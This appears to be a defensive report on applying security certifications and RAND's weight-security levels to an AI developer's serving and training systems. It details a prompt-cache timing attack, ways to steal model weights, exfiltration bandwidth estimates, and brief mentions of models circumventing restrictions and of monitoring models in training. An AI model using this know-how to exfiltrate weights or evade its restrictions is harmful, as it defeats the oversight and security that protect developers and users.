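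A developer can often reach a high FedRAMP level faster through a host, because the host has already done most of the certification work and may already have the agency's approval. But the host decides when new models and features arrive. When Anthropic announced in June 2025 that Claude had approval for FedRAMP High work on Bedrock, the available models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both about a year old or older. A developer with its own certification can add models on its own schedule, but it must also produce the quarterly reports, pay for the yearly assessment and take responsibility for incidents.

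Since November 2, each Marketplace listing has shown the outside services a product relies on, how the product uses them and whether they have FedRAMP Certification. This helps buyers find out whose machines a model runs on.

### When a new model enters a certified service

A certified AI service may change its model several times between yearly assessments. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts significant changes into three types and gives AI examples for two of them. Adding a model to an approved AI service is an adaptive change, as long as it doesn't expose federal customer data to new services. Adding an AI capability that affects that data differently, or training on the data, is a transformative change.

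The table applies these rules to Brindle. A dagger (†) marks an interpretation.

| Change at Brindle | Type | Notice to FedRAMP and agencies |
|---|---|---|
| More servers to meet demand | Routine recurring | None |
| A new model in the existing API | Adaptive | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| A search feature that sends agency queries to an outside company | Transformative | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then again after finishing and after checking the change |
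| Training on agencies' conversations | Transformative | As above |
| An agent that can edit an agency's files, where the model could only chat before | Transformative† | As above |
| A move from Class C to Class D | Class change | A new application |

Under the earlier rules, a provider had to give 30 days' notice of any significant change. The new rules suit AI developers better, and they also benefit agencies, because a replacement model may fix a weakness in the old one. OpenAI plans to use the notification process to bring its government edition closer to the commercial one. In September 2026, Anthropic added Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, 2026). Under the Consolidated Rules, which become mandatory for existing Rev5 services in January, an addition like this would normally be classed as adaptive.

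A new model may not always belong in the adaptive category. Adaptive changes are supposed to create no substantial security risk that needs close assessment. A new model can run on the same servers, behind the same firewall, and still be much easier to manipulate than the old one, or much better at finding ways around its restrictions. Brindle has to evaluate every change and record its reasoning, so it could classify such a model as transformative. But FedRAMP's own example supports classifying it as adaptive, and a developer in a hurry will probably follow that example.

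After an adaptive change, Brindle should verify that existing functions still work and that the configuration is secure. For a new model, that means repeating checks like the two on network traffic. The change rules do not require Brindle to test how the model responds to hostile prompts. Agencies may learn of the new model up to two weeks after it goes into service. An agency that wants to test each model first should therefore select a fixed version in its API requests and switch only when its own tests are complete.

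## Which ordinary controls carry over to model-serving and training systems

Most of the controls that these assessors examine are older than language models. Many of them, such as approving access requests, encrypting disks and reviewing logs, work well at an AI developer. Others rely on assumptions that don't hold for a training cluster, for instance that any machine can be restarted within two weeks, or that its owner knows in advance what software it will run.

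The table matches 16 controls across the frameworks and grades them. "Carries over" means an assessor can test the control much as they would at any software company. "Needs adapting" means the control's purpose still applies, but the test, deadline or list of things to check has to change. "Fits poorly" means the usual tool may not run on the hardware, or the usual evidence reveals little about the risk. FedRAMP publishes the links between its indicators and many of the controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. The other matches are by subject, and an assessor could defend different ones. The training rows apply only if the developer has put its training cluster in scope, as Brindle did for ISO 27001.

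| Control | SOC 2 criterion | ISO 27001 Annex A | NIST SP 800-53 control; FedRAMP indicator | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving: customer separation | CC6.1 | 8.3, 8.22 | SC-4, SC-39; Ensuring Least Privilege | Needs adapting |
| Serving: encryption in transit and at rest | CC6.1, CC6.7 | 8.24 | SC-8, SC-28 | Carries over |
| Serving: retention and deletion of prompts | C1.1, C1.2 | 8.10 | SI-12; Removing Unwanted Data | Needs adapting |
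| Serving: logging | CC7.2 | 8.15, 8.16 | AU-2, AU-6; Reviewing Logs | Carries over |
| Serving: availability | A1.1 to A1.3 | 8.6, 8.13, 8.14 | CP-9, CP-10; Testing Recovery Capabilities | Carries over |
| Serving: incident response | CC7.3 to CC7.5 | 5.24 to 5.27 | IR-4, IR-8; Reviewing Incident Response Procedures | Needs adapting |
| Model release: approval and version records | CC8.1 | 8.32 | CM-3; Logging Changes | Carries over |
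| Model release: testing for altered behaviour | CC8.1 | 8.29 | CM-3 (2), CM-4 (2); Validating Throughout Deployment | Fits poorly |
| Training: researchers' access | CC6.2, CC6.3 | 5.18, 8.2 | AC-2, AC-6; Authorizing Just-in-Time | Needs adapting |
| Training: service accounts and secrets | CC6.1 | 5.16, 5.17 | IA-5, SC-12; Automating Secret Management | Carries over |
| Training: inventory of checkpoints and datasets | CC6.1 | 5.9 | CM-8, CM-12; Generating Inventories | Needs adapting |
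| Training: third-party code | CC6.8 | 5.21, 8.19 | CM-7, SR-3; Monitoring Supply Chain Risk | Needs adapting |
| Training: patching during long runs | CC7.1 | 8.8 | SI-2 | Needs adapting |
| Training: encryption between machines | CC6.7 | 8.20, 8.24 | SC-8 (1) | Fits poorly |
| Training: scanning every machine | CC6.8, CC7.1 | 8.7, 8.8 | SI-3, RA-5 | Fits poorly |
| Training: physical security, including rented sites | CC6.4, CC9.2 | 5.22, 7.1, 7.2 | PE-3, SA-9; Mitigating Supply Chain Risk | Carries over |

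### Keeping customers apart in batches and caches

Brindle separates its API customers with accounts and permissions, like any other online service, and an assessor can test those in the usual way. But a model server also has two places where different customers' data come together.

One is the batch, a group of prompts from unrelated customers that a server processes together. Servers batch prompts because accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that run and train models, work efficiently only when they process many requests at once. A programming error in batching could send one customer's answer to another. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check how the provider isolates requests from one another in memory. Brindle's accountant could also test this directly by sending thousands of requests from two accounts at the same moment, with a different code word in each account's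 prompts, and checking that neither account receives the other's code word.

The other is the prompt cache, which stores the intermediate results of processing the start of a prompt so that the server can skip that work when a later prompt has the same opening. Because the response then starts sooner, if customers share a cache, anyone can send a guess at another customer's text and infer from a quick response that somebody recently sent the same words.

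Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this leak in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times from the second account with 250 for entirely new prompts. They found caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, unrelated customers shared a cache. At least five providers made changes after learning of the results. CC6.1 covers such a leak in principle, but an accountant who checked only account permissions would have missed it.

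Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Where the Savings Go* that commercial APIs now generally limit a cache to one organisation, workspace or account. OpenAI states that it does not share prompt caches between organisations, and Microsoft's *Prompt caching* gives the same assurance for Azure subscriptions. Users within one account can still share a cache. If a software company serves 500 clinics through a single Brindle account, all 500 share a cache by default, and Brindle cannot tell them apart unless the company passes on a label for each clinic. OpenAI offers a cache key for this purpose and notes that separate keys help prevent one user from probing for another's text.

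A SOC 2 report lists duties like this as complementary user entity controls, meaning steps the customer must take for the company's controls to work. A customer who resells access to a model should look for the cache key in that list.

Providers shared caches to save computation by reusing prefixes across users, and a provider that separates every user gives up that saving. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites measurements of real traffic with prefix reuse of up to 30% across different users, so an assessor should expect some pressure to widen the sharing again. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for an inventory of every cache, which the auditor compares with the system's design documents, and for evidence of how the provider partitions each cache and defends it against timing attacks. An assessor would get stronger evidence by running Gu and colleagues' method with two test accounts than by reading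 the documents.

### Encryption on the serving side

Encryption is among the easiest controls to carry over. The Cloud Security Alliance expects a model provider to encrypt weights, training data and logs at rest with an approved algorithm such as AES-256, and to use TLS 1.2 or later for data in transit. It also expects cryptographic libraries to be certified to a recognised standard such as FIPS 140, which the US government uses for cryptographic modules. An assessor can inspect the storage settings, try to connect to the API without encryption, and read the key management system's log to see who used which key.

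A model server has to decrypt the weights and the prompt to use them, so encrypted disks do not stop an intruder who controls the server. Vendors and developers are working on hardware that would narrow this gap. In 2024, OpenAI listed trusted computing for accelerators first among six added measures to protect weights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. Until a developer can show that it uses such hardware, an assessor should not take "encrypted at rest and in transit" to mean that weights and prompts are also protected during use.

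OpenAI may keep the encrypted contents of its prompt caches in storage attached to the GPUs. A list of encrypted stores that includes only databases and backups would omit this storage.

### Deleting a prompt from everywhere

Suppose Brindle promises to delete API prompts after 30 days. At an ordinary software company, the assessor would sample some deletion requests and check the database. At Brindle, a prompt can also remain in the abuse-review store, the cache, a backup, a file that an engineer saved while debugging, or a set of difficult examples for testing the next model. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to follow sampled deletion requests through to completion and to ask how the provider confirms removal from systems that replicate data. The assessor could test this by sending ten prompts with unique phrases from a test account, then searching every store for those phrases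 on day 31.

Cache lifetimes show how much detail such a promise needs. For older models, OpenAI either clears a cache after roughly 5 to 10 minutes without use, and within an hour at most, or keeps it for up to 24 hours. Models that support both options default to the longer one unless the customer has a zero data retention agreement. For GPT-5.6 and later models, customers choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, but OpenAI may keep entries longer, so neither figure is a deletion deadline. A deletion policy should still mention caches even though they hold numbers computed from the prompt rather than its text.

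If Brindle trains a model on a conversation, deleting the stored conversation afterwards does not change the model. Brindle avoids this problem for API customers by promising in their contracts not to train on their data. The assessor can check that promise by getting the list of datasets used to train a recent model and tracing where each came from.

### Logs, spare capacity and incidents

Most logging controls need no change. An assessor asks which events Brindle records, picks a few real logins or configuration changes, and looks for them in the log. The main difference is that a log of API requests may contain the prompts, so people who can read the log can read customers' data. FedRAMP has an indicator on limiting access to logs based on their sensitivity, and the Cloud Security Alliance looks for data minimisation in logs. Brindle could log the time, account, model version and length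 of each request and keep the text in a separate store with fewer readers.

Availability controls also carry over, but spare accelerators make them expensive. Suppose Brindle's API needs 600 model servers at its busiest hour, spread evenly over three sites. If one site fails then, the other two must supply all 600, so each site needs 300 and Brindle has to pay for 900. Brindle might prefer to switch customers to a smaller model in an emergency, which keeps the API running but changes the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance wants proof that a provider has tested serving from other infrastructure, and that a restored model performs as it did before. An assessor should therefore check which model responded during the test, as well as whether the API stayed up.

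Brindle can respond to a stolen password or a broken server with the same plan as any other company, but it needs a fuller plan for incidents that involve the model. If the API shows one customer a passage from another's contract, the cause could be a shared cache, a mixed-up batch or a model that memorised its training data, and each needs a different fix. The Cloud Security Alliance asks how the provider identifies the affected model versions and isolates the compromised parts. An assessor can read the record of a past incident or watch Brindle rehearse its response to this one.

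Time limits make a response plan much easier to test because an assessor could check them against timestamps. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring of models in training and testing finds worrying activity. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

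### Treating a model release as a software change

Baker Tilly recommends putting model updates and retraining through formal change management, like any other change to a production system. Models suit this process better than ordinary software in one respect. Engineers sometimes edit live servers by hand, although a FedRAMP indicator favours redeploying a controlled version instead. A model release replaces one large file with another, with no editing by hand, and Brindle can compute a short fingerprint that identifies the file exactly.

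Suppose Brindle replaces Model 4 with Model 5 on its API. The ticket holds the new file's fingerprint, two approvals, the test results, a plan to move traffic over in stages, and instructions for returning to Model 4. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to assemble the full list of releases from model registries, training records and deployment logs, and to include emergency releases in the sample. As with access grants, the accountant examining Brindle should start from the servers' own records, which in this case show the files they loaded.

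| What the accountant asks | What the ticket and its records can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the approved model the one in use? | The fingerprints on the ticket and the live servers match | How the model behaves |
| Did Brindle test it first? | The tests ran before release, and the scores met limits set in advance | Behaviour on prompts unlike the tests |
| Did the right people approve it? | Names and times | Whether the approvers could have known what had changed |
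| Can Brindle go back? | A rehearsal restored Model 4 | Whether Model 4 has faults of its own that Model 5 corrected |

The gap in the second row is much wider for models than for ordinary software. If a patch changes 40 lines of billing code, a reviewer can read all 40 and work out what they affect. Further training can change all of a model's billions of numbers at once, and nobody can tell which answers will change by comparing the old and new files. Tests are the only practical evidence of what changed, and they cover a tiny share of what customers will send.

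Suppose Brindle tests whether Model 5 reveals a customer's confidential instructions, and sees no failures in 1,000 prompts. If the prompts are representative of real traffic, Brindle can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3% (three divided by the number of tests). At ten million requests a day, that could mean almost 30,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to 100 failures a day, Brindle would need about 300,000 tests with no failures. The prompts are also unlikely to be representative, because customers invent new uses and attackers look for prompts that Brindle did not think of.

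A system's behaviour can also change without a new model. Brindle might compress the weights to save memory, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every prompt, or loosen a safety filter. A narrow definition of "model change" would exempt these from the process. The Cloud Security Alliance avoids this by asking for a documented baseline, so that any departure from it needs a ticket. The baseline includes compressed variants, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for the model), the API settings and the limits that test scores must meet.

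No test before release can show for certain how a model will behave, so monitoring after release matters more for models than for other software. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that auditors artificially change a model's behaviour and check whether the provider's monitoring raises an alarm. Brindle could run the same check on a spare server, for instance with a copy of Model 5 that refuses one harmless request in ten.

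Customers can protect themselves if they have enough control over when models change. The guidelines therefore also cover whether customers can stay on a particular version or reject an update, and whether they are told about changes that could affect their own software. An accountant can compare the dates of those notices with the dates the servers loaded each model. Brindle should also show that it empties its caches when it switches models in either direction, because one model can't use another's intermediate results.

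If Model 5 starts leaking customers' instructions on a Saturday night, Brindle should go back to Model 4 first and complete the paperwork on Monday. The Cloud Security Alliance accepts approval after the event for true emergencies, but wants auditors to compare the list of emergency changes with alarms and incident records. An emergency change with no matching alarm was probably a routine change that was running late.

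### Researchers, jobs and secrets on a training cluster

Researchers have good reasons to want broad access. Someone trying to explain a bad result may need yesterday's checkpoint, a colleague's code and a dataset that nobody expected to matter. Formally requesting each one would take longer than the experiment. But each additional account that can read a checkpoint is one more that an attacker could compromise.

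OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, an internal service that sends each access request to the approvers named in a policy. The policy can be strict or flexible depending on the resource. Access to storage that contains model weights requires approval from several people, and access to sensitive resources expires after a set time. This is the just-in-time access that FedRAMP expects "for all user and non-user accounts and services". An assessor can sample sessions that opened the weight storage and check that each had enough approvals and an unexpired grant.

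Training jobs complicate the expiry, because a job can run for weeks. NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) addresses this problem. It adapts 60 controls from SP 800-53 to supercomputers, including those that train AI models. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May. Asking people to log in again could break long-running work, and according to the draft, the time before they must do so "is often set to infinity". The draft suggests instead separating a person's login from the job it started. Brindle could end a researcher's session after eight hours while the job continues under its own identity.

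A service account is an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. It needs as much attention as a researcher's account, because a job that writes checkpoints can usually read them too. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for a complete list of the people and automated systems that can change a model, and tells auditors to compare it with login records. Auditors should also confirm that someone without permission cannot start a training run.

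NIST's design limits what each account can reach by dividing a cluster into four zones for user login, administration, computation and storage. Users can enter only the computing machines that the scheduling software has assigned to them. Only administrators can log in to the storage machines, so researchers read and write files through the file system. This arrangement gives researchers far more freedom than a production engineer has, but only in the parts of the cluster where they need it.

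Controls on secrets, such as passwords and digital keys, carry over well. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI keeps credentials in key management services. Long jobs need one adjustment, because a job that reads a password only when it starts will fail if Brindle changes that password three weeks later, and repeated failures will create pressure to stop changing passwords. A job that requests a fresh short-lived key every hour avoids the problem. The assessor should check the record of key changes and search for keys that people have pasted into code. Researchers' experimental notebooks are a likely place to find them, and the Cloud Security Alliance includes notebooks in its checks on secure development.

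### Keeping track of checkpoints, datasets and borrowed code

A company's asset register might list its servers, laptops and databases and be reviewed once a year. Training produces valuable files much more often than that. If Brindle saves a checkpoint every two hours during a 60-day run, the run creates 720 checkpoints, and researchers copy some for experiments. Each copy can be compressed, trained further or used to teach a smaller model, and the resulting models also need protection.

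So software has to generate the inventory. FedRAMP has an indicator on generating inventories automatically from authoritative sources, and the Cloud Security Alliance calls for a versioned register of training data, source code and weights that records where each model came from and where it is in use. Auditors should compare the register with the logs of training jobs. At Brindle, the assessor could also list every very large file in storage and look for any missing from the register, such as a checkpoint in a former employee's folder, which would be a more serious finding than a missing laptop.

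Under the guidelines, developers should record each dataset's source, sensitivity, purpose and retention period, and which models were trained on it. This last record also helps a developer show that it has kept a promise not to train on customers' prompts. It doesn't reveal whether someone has planted harmful examples in a dataset from a reputable source.

On a production server, Brindle can list the approved programs and block everything else. But NIST says such a list may be impractical where users bring, write or compile their own software, because it would need constant updating. It recommends running that software without special privileges, separating projects from each other, and keeping users' software out of the management and storage zones. The assessor then tests these limits instead of a list, for example by running a harmless program from an ordinary researcher's account that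 tries to open another project's files.

Some checks on the code itself are still possible. FedRAMP has an indicator on automatically monitoring third-party software for newly reported vulnerabilities, and the Cloud Security Alliance suggests mandatory code review and scanning for the scripts that prepare data and train models. These checks can work for the code behind a major training run, since many people use it and it changes slowly. They are much less realistic for a script that one researcher downloads and deletes the same day.

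### Patching during a run that lasts weeks

Suppose Brindle's policy gives staff 14 days to fix a critical flaw, and one in the accelerators' driver software becomes public on day 10 of a 60-day run. The machines in a large run compute each step together and exchange results before the next step, so if Brindle restarts one machine, the others have to wait for it.

NIST recognises that jobs may outlast an organisation's patching deadline and says they need "special handling", without prescribing any. Brindle has two main choices.

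A developer can patch machines during a training run by saving a checkpoint, stopping, installing the patch and continuing. If this takes 12 hours, one pause adds about 0.8% to a 60-day run. Pausing every two weeks would mean four pauses, which would add two days, or about 3.3%. Researchers worry more that a new driver may produce very slightly different calculations and disrupt the training. They can reduce that risk by repeating some finished steps on a few patched machines and comparing the results before they patch the rest.

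Or Brindle can wait until day 60 and protect the cluster in another way, for instance by switching off the vulnerable feature or cutting the machines off from the network an attacker would use to reach it. The assessor should then expect an exception written before the deadline, with an owner and an end date, and should test the substitute protection on live machines. The end date needs particular attention because a temporary exception can easily become permanent if the next run starts the day after this one ends.

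Neither choice exempts the whole cluster from patching. The machines where users log in and administrators work don't take part in the computation, so Brindle can patch them on the normal schedule. An intruder would probably reach these machines first. Brindle can also prioritize its repairs. *Pragmatic Security Audits* describes how staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, while installing a complex supercomputer, scanned it with standard industry tools and ranked the flaws by risk so that they could fix the high-threat ones first. An assessor who finds 400 open flaws on a training cluster learns more from such a ranking than from the total.

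### Where accelerator hardware resists ordinary tools

Training clusters give up isolation between machines to gain speed. The machines are configured to trust one another and exchange data almost constantly, so anything that delays each exchange slows the whole run.

Encryption between machines is the clearest example of an ordinary control that may not carry over. NIST writes that encrypting a supercomputer's internal traffic "may not be practical at this time", although better hardware may change this. It suggests instead using private networks that outsiders cannot reach. An assessor can test that isolation by trying to connect from outside. A private network protects less than encryption would, because an intruder who has taken over one machine may be able to read what the others send.

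A government customer may also require validated encryption. Validation applies to a particular version of a cryptographic module that a laboratory has tested on particular platforms. A new accelerator or network card can reach the market before anyone has validated its built-in encryption. If Brindle uses such hardware, its encryption can probably work and still fail the requirement. Brindle should document the gap and a date for closing it, and avoid describing the product as compliant until the gap is closed.

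Scanning agents, which search a machine for malware or known flaws, pose a similar problem because they use some of its processor time and memory. In a synchronised run, thousands of machines wait for the slowest one, so a scan that delays one machine by a minute can delay all of them. Some agents may not support the hardware. NIST also finds that periodic scans of very large file systems are often infeasible, and warns that many machines may repeatedly scan the same shared files.

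Its draft offers a sensible alternative to scanning every machine. If the machines are identical, it may be enough to scan one of them, and if they have no disks and load their software from a common image, it is enough to scan the image. The assessor then has to confirm that the machines are identical, for example with a lighter test that compares the software's fingerprint on a random sample of them with that of the scanned copy. This approach won't find malware that exists only in one machine's memory.

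Parts of the NIST draft suit scientific computing better than AI. Where logging everything would be too slow, it calls for the most detailed logs in the management zone and the least detailed in the storage and computing zones. It also advises against spending much on backups of intermediate results, which "have little innate value" in many simulations. But an unfinished model is also an intermediate result, and it may be worth more than everything else Brindle owns. A developer that adopts the overlay should therefore raise the priority of logs from the machines that hold checkpoints, at least for events such as opening or copying one. The draft allows for this by inviting organisations to customise the overlay.

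One of its accelerator controls needs no such correction. A system should clear a user's data from an accelerator before assigning it to the next user. On a rented cluster the next user may be another company, so Brindle should ask its host for evidence that it does this, or test it by filling an accelerator's memory with a known pattern, releasing the accelerator, requesting it again from a second account and looking for the pattern.

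### Physical security in somebody else's building

Locks, cameras and visitor lists protect accelerators as well as they protect any other computers. Brindle can show the assessor the access list and entry records for its own site, but not for the second hosting company's data centre, where Brindle's training cluster is.

The evidence therefore comes from the host's attestation, such as a SOC 2 report. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that the model provider has reviewed such reports and that the provider's contracts require the host to dispose of equipment securely. Brindle's assessor should also check which buildings the report covers. The host may have opened a new building for accelerators after the accountant's last visit, so even a sound report could exclude the building Brindle uses.

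Hardware that leaves the building may also contain training data or model weights. Machines in a large cluster fail often, and a disk that technicians replace may contain pieces of a checkpoint. The assessor can pick several failed disks by serial number and ask for proof that the host destroyed or erased each one. When a provider ships training data or weights on physical media, the Cloud Security Alliance expects encryption, tamper-evident packaging and a record of everyone who handled them.

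Some developers make broad promises about such sites. For its deployments in other countries, OpenAI promises continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models, and protections against physical and insider threats that increase with the models' capability. An assessor needs more specific evidence, such as a list of the host's technicians who can open a rack and the date someone last reviewed it.

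### Can research work under production controls?

One argument for narrow scopes was that production controls would slow research badly, and a developer might then fall behind competitors that don't use them. This is largely true of change approval, because nobody would read hundreds of requests a day for experiments that mostly fail.

It is weaker for access, isolation and monitoring, where developers have tried stricter controls and kept working. In 2024, OpenAI required several approvals for access to stored weights. It later restricted employees to projects they were specifically cleared for and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

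In the best-documented case, from the summer of 2026, OpenAI responded to a security incident involving Hugging Face by pausing frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It now requires stronger isolation for work that runs model-written code, has cut permanent privileges, and has removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The network design is meant to keep a compromised job from reaching the internet or other internal networks unless other controls also fail.

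OpenAI reports that this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", including a two-week pause in one form of training on its latest models for release. On August 18, a significant number of jobs involving its Astra model had still not moved to the new environment. The added monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

This is OpenAI's own account, and the company's published SOC 2 and ISO 27001 scopes do not independently confirm it, because they cover customer services. It is still fairly good evidence, since a company has little reason to exaggerate how much its security work delayed its products. It suggests that research can continue under much stricter isolation, with noticeable delays, and that a leading developer did not consider those delays worth accepting until something went wrong.

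Brindle can limit the burden by applying strict controls at the edges of the cluster and looser ones inside it. Researchers could change their code and start experiments without approval, as long as the work stays in its own isolated space. Brindle would require production-style approval to read a checkpoint directly, copy one out of the cluster or move a finished model to the weight store. An assessor would then have perhaps a few hundred approvals a year to test, each important enough that someone would have read the request before approving it.

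## Protecting model weights from theft: what the certifications do not require

Brindle's approval rules at the edge of its training cluster would keep a researcher from casually copying a checkpoint. A determined thief is much harder to stop, and none of the three certifications specifies how capable a thief the company's defenses should keep out.

### Why weights differ from other secrets

Brindle can cancel stolen passwords, but it has no way to disable a stolen copy of its model's weights. A thief with one complete copy has all of the model's capabilities and can keep using them after Brindle discovers the theft.

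*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, is the usual reference on this problem. It cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), so someone who steals the weights avoids almost all of the expense. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

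The thief may also be a state. RAND considers the price of an attack a misleading measure of safety against states, although security teams often use such figures, for instance $500,000 to buy or develop a way into the Chrome browser. States keep a stock of attack tools and reuse them, so one more attack costs them little. Government experts also told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks.

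A state can steal an encrypted file before it is able to read it. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that intelligence services may already be collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. It also reports that on December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened encryption, though US authorities added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A checkpoint recorded in transit between Brindle's two hosting companies might become readable in a few years, but by then the model would probably be worth much less.

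### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, five of them specific to AI. Many of the 38 are familiar, such as exploiting unpatched software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. The list also includes bribery, armed break-ins and malicious devices, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of whatever it connects to.

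RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. The experts estimated each class's chance of success with each method in a single operation against an average technology company, and scored it from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Getting a trained agent hired scored 1 for criminal groups, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. Bribery scored 4 even for criminal groups.

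RAND based the security levels largely on these scores, generally placing a protective measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack method that the measure blocks.

| Level | Attackers the protection should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | None specified |
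| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

A score of 1 describes a single attempt, so the overall risk can be much higher when several groups try. If ten groups each have a 15% chance of success and act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

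The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. It describes the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

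### How long it takes to copy a model out

The size of the weights helps the defender because larger files take longer to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about nine days, which gives Brindle far more time to notice.

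At Brindle, a mistake left 40 model servers with an open route to the internet for three days. At 1 gigabit per second, an intruder on one server could have copied the model 32 times in that period. A limit of 10 megabits per second on each server would have kept that intruder to about a third of the model. But an intruder on all 40 could have copied a different part from each and finished in under six hours, so a limit needs to cover the total data leaving the environment.

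The thief may also need less than the full terabyte. Models work fairly well at four bits per parameter, which halves the file, and RAND suspects that part of a model could provide dangerous abilities. It therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. On that assumption, copying the weights at 10 megabits per second would take 22 hours instead of nine days.

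RAND's suggested limits are much stricter. One option at SL3 is to let researchers run any code on the weights, in an environment that releases less than 1% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is less than 10 gigabytes a year in total. At SL4, hardware such as a deliberately slow cable limits every outgoing connection, with a suggested total of 5% of the weights' size per year.

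Such limits suit a weight store or a research cluster better than a busy API. Suppose Brindle's API sends ten million answers a day, each 2,000 bytes long. That is 20 gigabytes a day, so a data centre with a yearly limit of 50 gigabytes would reach it in two and a half days. If Brindle instead isolates each of its 600 model servers and limits them separately, each sends about 12 gigabytes a year, which is under the limit. But an attacker who controls many of the servers could again combine their allowances. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure, with some calling it incredibly useful and others calling it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Based on these figures, both groups could be right about different systems.

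### A certified programme compared with the levels

When RAND (2024) announced the study, it named several measures that developers should adopt first, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hiring outsiders to attack the defences. None was widely used at the time, but RAND thought all were feasible within a year.

A well-run certified programme would already meet much of SL2, provided the developer puts the weights in scope. SL2 is mostly good general practice, such as multifactor authentication, encrypted storage, supplier reviews and an outside penetration test. It adds a few requirements for weights, including keeping them on servers and never on laptops, and preventing or regularly searching for stray copies.

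The certifications fall further short of SL3 than of SL2. Brindle gives its staff 14 days to fix a critical flaw, which an assessor could accept under any of the three schemes. That also meets SL2, which allows 21 days for production systems, but not SL3, which allows seven.

The table compares six measures. "Required" means required for systems in scope. ISO 27001's reference controls apply unless the company justifies leaving them out.

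| Measure | RAND's benchmark | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people with access | SL3: at most 20 people can make copies, 50 can work directly with weights on an isolated network, and 100 can run code under an output limit | Required in principle: access according to need, with no number | Required in principle: access according to need and only when needed, with no number |
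| Hardened interfaces to weights | SL3: even authorised people work through software that makes copying difficult | Permitted, not mentioned | A small attack surface is required; interfaces to weights are not mentioned |
| Limits on outbound data | SL3 for some interfaces; SL4 for every connection, in hardware | Controls on moving data out are required, with no limit on volume | Limits on network traffic are required, with no limit on volume |
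| Confidential computing | SL4, when available | Permitted, not mentioned | Permitted, not mentioned |
| Insider vetting | SL3: extensive screening every six months for people with access; SL4: a programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff | ISO: background checks in proportion to risk; SOC 2: a consideration, not a fixed check | Screening is required on Rev5, but not at RAND's frequency |
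| Hostile testing | SL3: an elite outside team with the code and employee credentials; SL4: repeated attempts to remove the weights | Permitted, and common as an ordinary penetration test | Penetration tests of the service are required on Rev5; an attempt to steal weights is not |

The rows on access and interfaces show how a company could do well in an audit and still fail SL3. For its ISO 27001 certificate, Brindle cut the number of people who can read checkpoints from 80 to 12. That is below RAND's benchmark, although some of RAND's experts wanted a number in the low tens and others saw no need for such a reduction. But if those 12 people can open the files on ordinary networked machines, they can also copy them, so Brindle fails SL3.

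RAND describes several ways to let people work with a model without being able to take its weights. For further training, a researcher could send inputs to the model and receive results and training signals without seeing the weights. The security team has to review such an interface closely, because even one that returns a single parameter at a time could expose all the weights to a program that calls it a trillion times. Researchers who need complete freedom could work in a locked room, on computers with no outside connections. RAND concedes that popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings give full access to the weights, so a developer that adopts these rules has to replace or isolate those tools.

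Confidential computing keeps the weights in a protected area of the hardware while a server is using them, so that only approved code can read them. RAND requires that the encryption key originate in the protected area and never leave it, that the code be signed and audited, and that nothing except the model's response come out. These conditions matter to an assessor because a company may list "confidential computing" among its controls without meeting any of them. In 2024, the versions for accelerators did not protect against physical attack.

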